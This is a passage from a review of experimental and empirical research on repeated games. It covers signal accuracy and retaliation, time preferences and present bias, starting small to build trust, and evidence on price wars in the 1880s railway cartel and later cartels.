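| Difference between the two | 36 points | 29 points |
| Difference that would make the rival indifferent | 24 points | 47 points |

Subjects cooperated more when signals were better, but the prediction about retaliation failed. With poor signals, they retaliated too little to deter defection, which gained a player 10 points immediately and lowered that player's expected payoff in the next round by only about 6. With accurate signals, they retaliated more than necessary, and the expected loss of about 15 points left the defector worse off.

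Subjects may have thought punishment was justified only by good evidence that their partner had defected. In the equilibrium, punishment gives players an incentive to cooperate, and it has to be stronger when the evidence is weak. Subjects also cooperated less after good signals when accuracy was low, and the data do not show whether they trusted the signal less or the partner less.

Researchers disagree about which strategies lenient people use. Kayaba and colleagues estimate that 60 to 80% of their subjects responded to the latest signal with some randomness. Fudenberg and colleagues added random strategies to their estimates, but concluded that most lenient subjects were looking back over several rounds. Either strategy could lead someone to ignore about half of all bad signals. The games also differed. Partners in Tokyo played 30 rounds on average and saw private signals, while those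 at Harvard played about eight and saw each other's moves.

Cooperation is much harder to sustain when partners change. Aoyagi and colleagues reproduce results by Duffy and Ochs, whose subjects met a random member of a small group in each round and saw only that partner's move. The subjects could not keep cooperation going, even in groups small enough that the threat of defection spreading could in theory deter players from defecting.

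### Payoffs spread over weeks

How patient people are is separate from how likely a game is to continue. In *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation*, Kim (2023) varied how much people discounted later rounds by spreading out the payments. Students at Brown University played 20 repeated games in one session, and one game was randomly selected for payment. One group received the first round's payoff the same day and each later round's payoff a week after the one before. For a second group, the interval was a month. The group paid weekly cooperated more than the group paid monthly.

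A third group, whose monthly payments began after a month's delay, cooperated more than the group whose monthly payments began at once. Kim attributes the difference to present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate payoffs. A constant δ does not capture present bias, because it discounts a one-month delay equally whether the delay starts today or next month.

Measuring people's patience and comparing it with their behaviour has given less clear results. In a separate online experiment, Kim had people play one round a week. Players with more present bias cooperated less, but measured discount factors were unrelated to cooperation. The payment experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, because patient and impatient people may differ in other ways, and some online players may have worried that their partner would drop out.

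Even so, the payment experiment cannot separate patience from trust, because both partners were paid on the same schedule, either weekly or monthly. A subject paid weekly had more to gain from future cooperation, but also had reason to expect more cooperation from the partner. Combining Kim's payment schedules with a computer known to play grim trigger would isolate the effect of patience.

In the study by Duffy and colleagues, subjects faced no strategic uncertainty, and the optimal plan did not depend on their patience. Patient subjects were still more likely to cooperate in the first round, but only among those who scored low on a reasoning test. Duffy and colleagues suggest that people who don't fully understand a game fall back on habits from outside the laboratory. A correlation between patience and cooperation may therefore partly reflect such habits.

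Differences in patience can help players coordinate. Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, studied repeated games in which players need to agree on who gets the higher payoff first. When discount factors differed, the less patient player tended to get it first, and even small differences made coordination failures much rarer.

### When starting small helps

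Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, asked whether starting with low stakes makes both sides better off. In each round, a sender chooses how much to trust a receiver, who then returns the trust or betrays it. Some receivers always return trust and the rest eventually betray it, but only the receiver knows their own type. The table shows some of the payoffs in the basic version.

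| | Sender | Receiver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trust | 24 | 15 | 39 |
| Low trust, returned | 32 | 22 | 54 |
| Low trust, betrayed | 20 | 42 | 62 |
| High trust, returned | 56 | 42 | 98 |
| High trust, betrayed | 0 | 80 | 80 |

A sender who starts with low trust risks 4 instead of 24. But the total in that round is lower than with high trust, whichever type the receiver is. Starting small therefore raises the total only if the sender would otherwise not trust at all.

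Kartal and colleagues compared four pairs of games. In each pair, one game let senders choose among several levels of trust, while the other let them trust only fully or not at all. The researchers varied the senders' payoffs and used computerised receivers to change the chance of meeting a trustworthy one. In the games with several levels, more senders followed the predicted gradual strategy than any other type, and it served them better than the alternatives.

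The option to start small raised joint payoffs in only one pair. In that pair, some receivers were computers that always betrayed, and senders gained relatively little from successful trust. Many senders therefore refused to trust when the choice was all or nothing, but would test the receiver with a small amount. In the other three pairs, most senders trusted fully when given the all-or-nothing choice, so the option to start small either made no difference or lowered joint payoffs. Kartal and colleagues suggest that lenders to the poor, who often begin with very small loans, should test whether they are being too cautious.

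### Railways and price wars

Laboratory games have two players and known rules. The most-studied real-market evidence comes from the Joint Executive Committee, the American railway cartel of the 1880s that Porter used to test the price-war theory. Aoyagi and Fréchette review this work. The main difficulty is inferring from the data when the firms were cooperating and when they were in a price war.

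Porter's 1983 study assumed that each period had the same chance of being a price war, regardless of what happened in the period before. In the theory, however, a war lasts for a set time, so a war in one week makes a war in the next more likely. Cosslett and Lee allowed for this persistence in 1985. The early estimates suggested that even in cooperative periods, the firms behaved more like ordinary competitors than like a monopoly.

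Ellison re-examined the railway cartel data in 1994 and found cooperation much closer to the monopoly level. He also identified several events that made a price war significantly more likely, which supports the idea that firms react to triggers. But he estimated that the added risk of war was too small to deter cheating, and he found signs of secret price cuts, which do not happen in Green and Porter's equilibrium. Both bad luck and actual cheating may therefore have caused the railway price wars.

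Whether a given risk of a price war deters a firm from cutting its price also depends on how much the firm values later profits. Aoyagi and colleagues note that public data rarely reveal firms' discount factors or private information. A price cut in such data could come from a firm that was short of cash or from one that suspected its rivals had cut prices first.

Later cartels tried to avoid relying on private signals. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, Levenstein and Suslow found that trade associations and joint sales agencies helped cartels by collecting and sharing information. Harrington and Skrzypacz found that members of the citric acid, vitamin and lysine cartels worked hard to show each other their sales, and traded among themselves to shift profits.

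The cartel evidence seems to conflict with the laboratory result that private signals are no obstacle to cooperation. But laboratory subjects faced a single partner and knew that each signal was 90% accurate, which is more than most firms know about their rivals. Known cartels are also not a random sample, because firms that collude without meetings or shared records are harder to catch.
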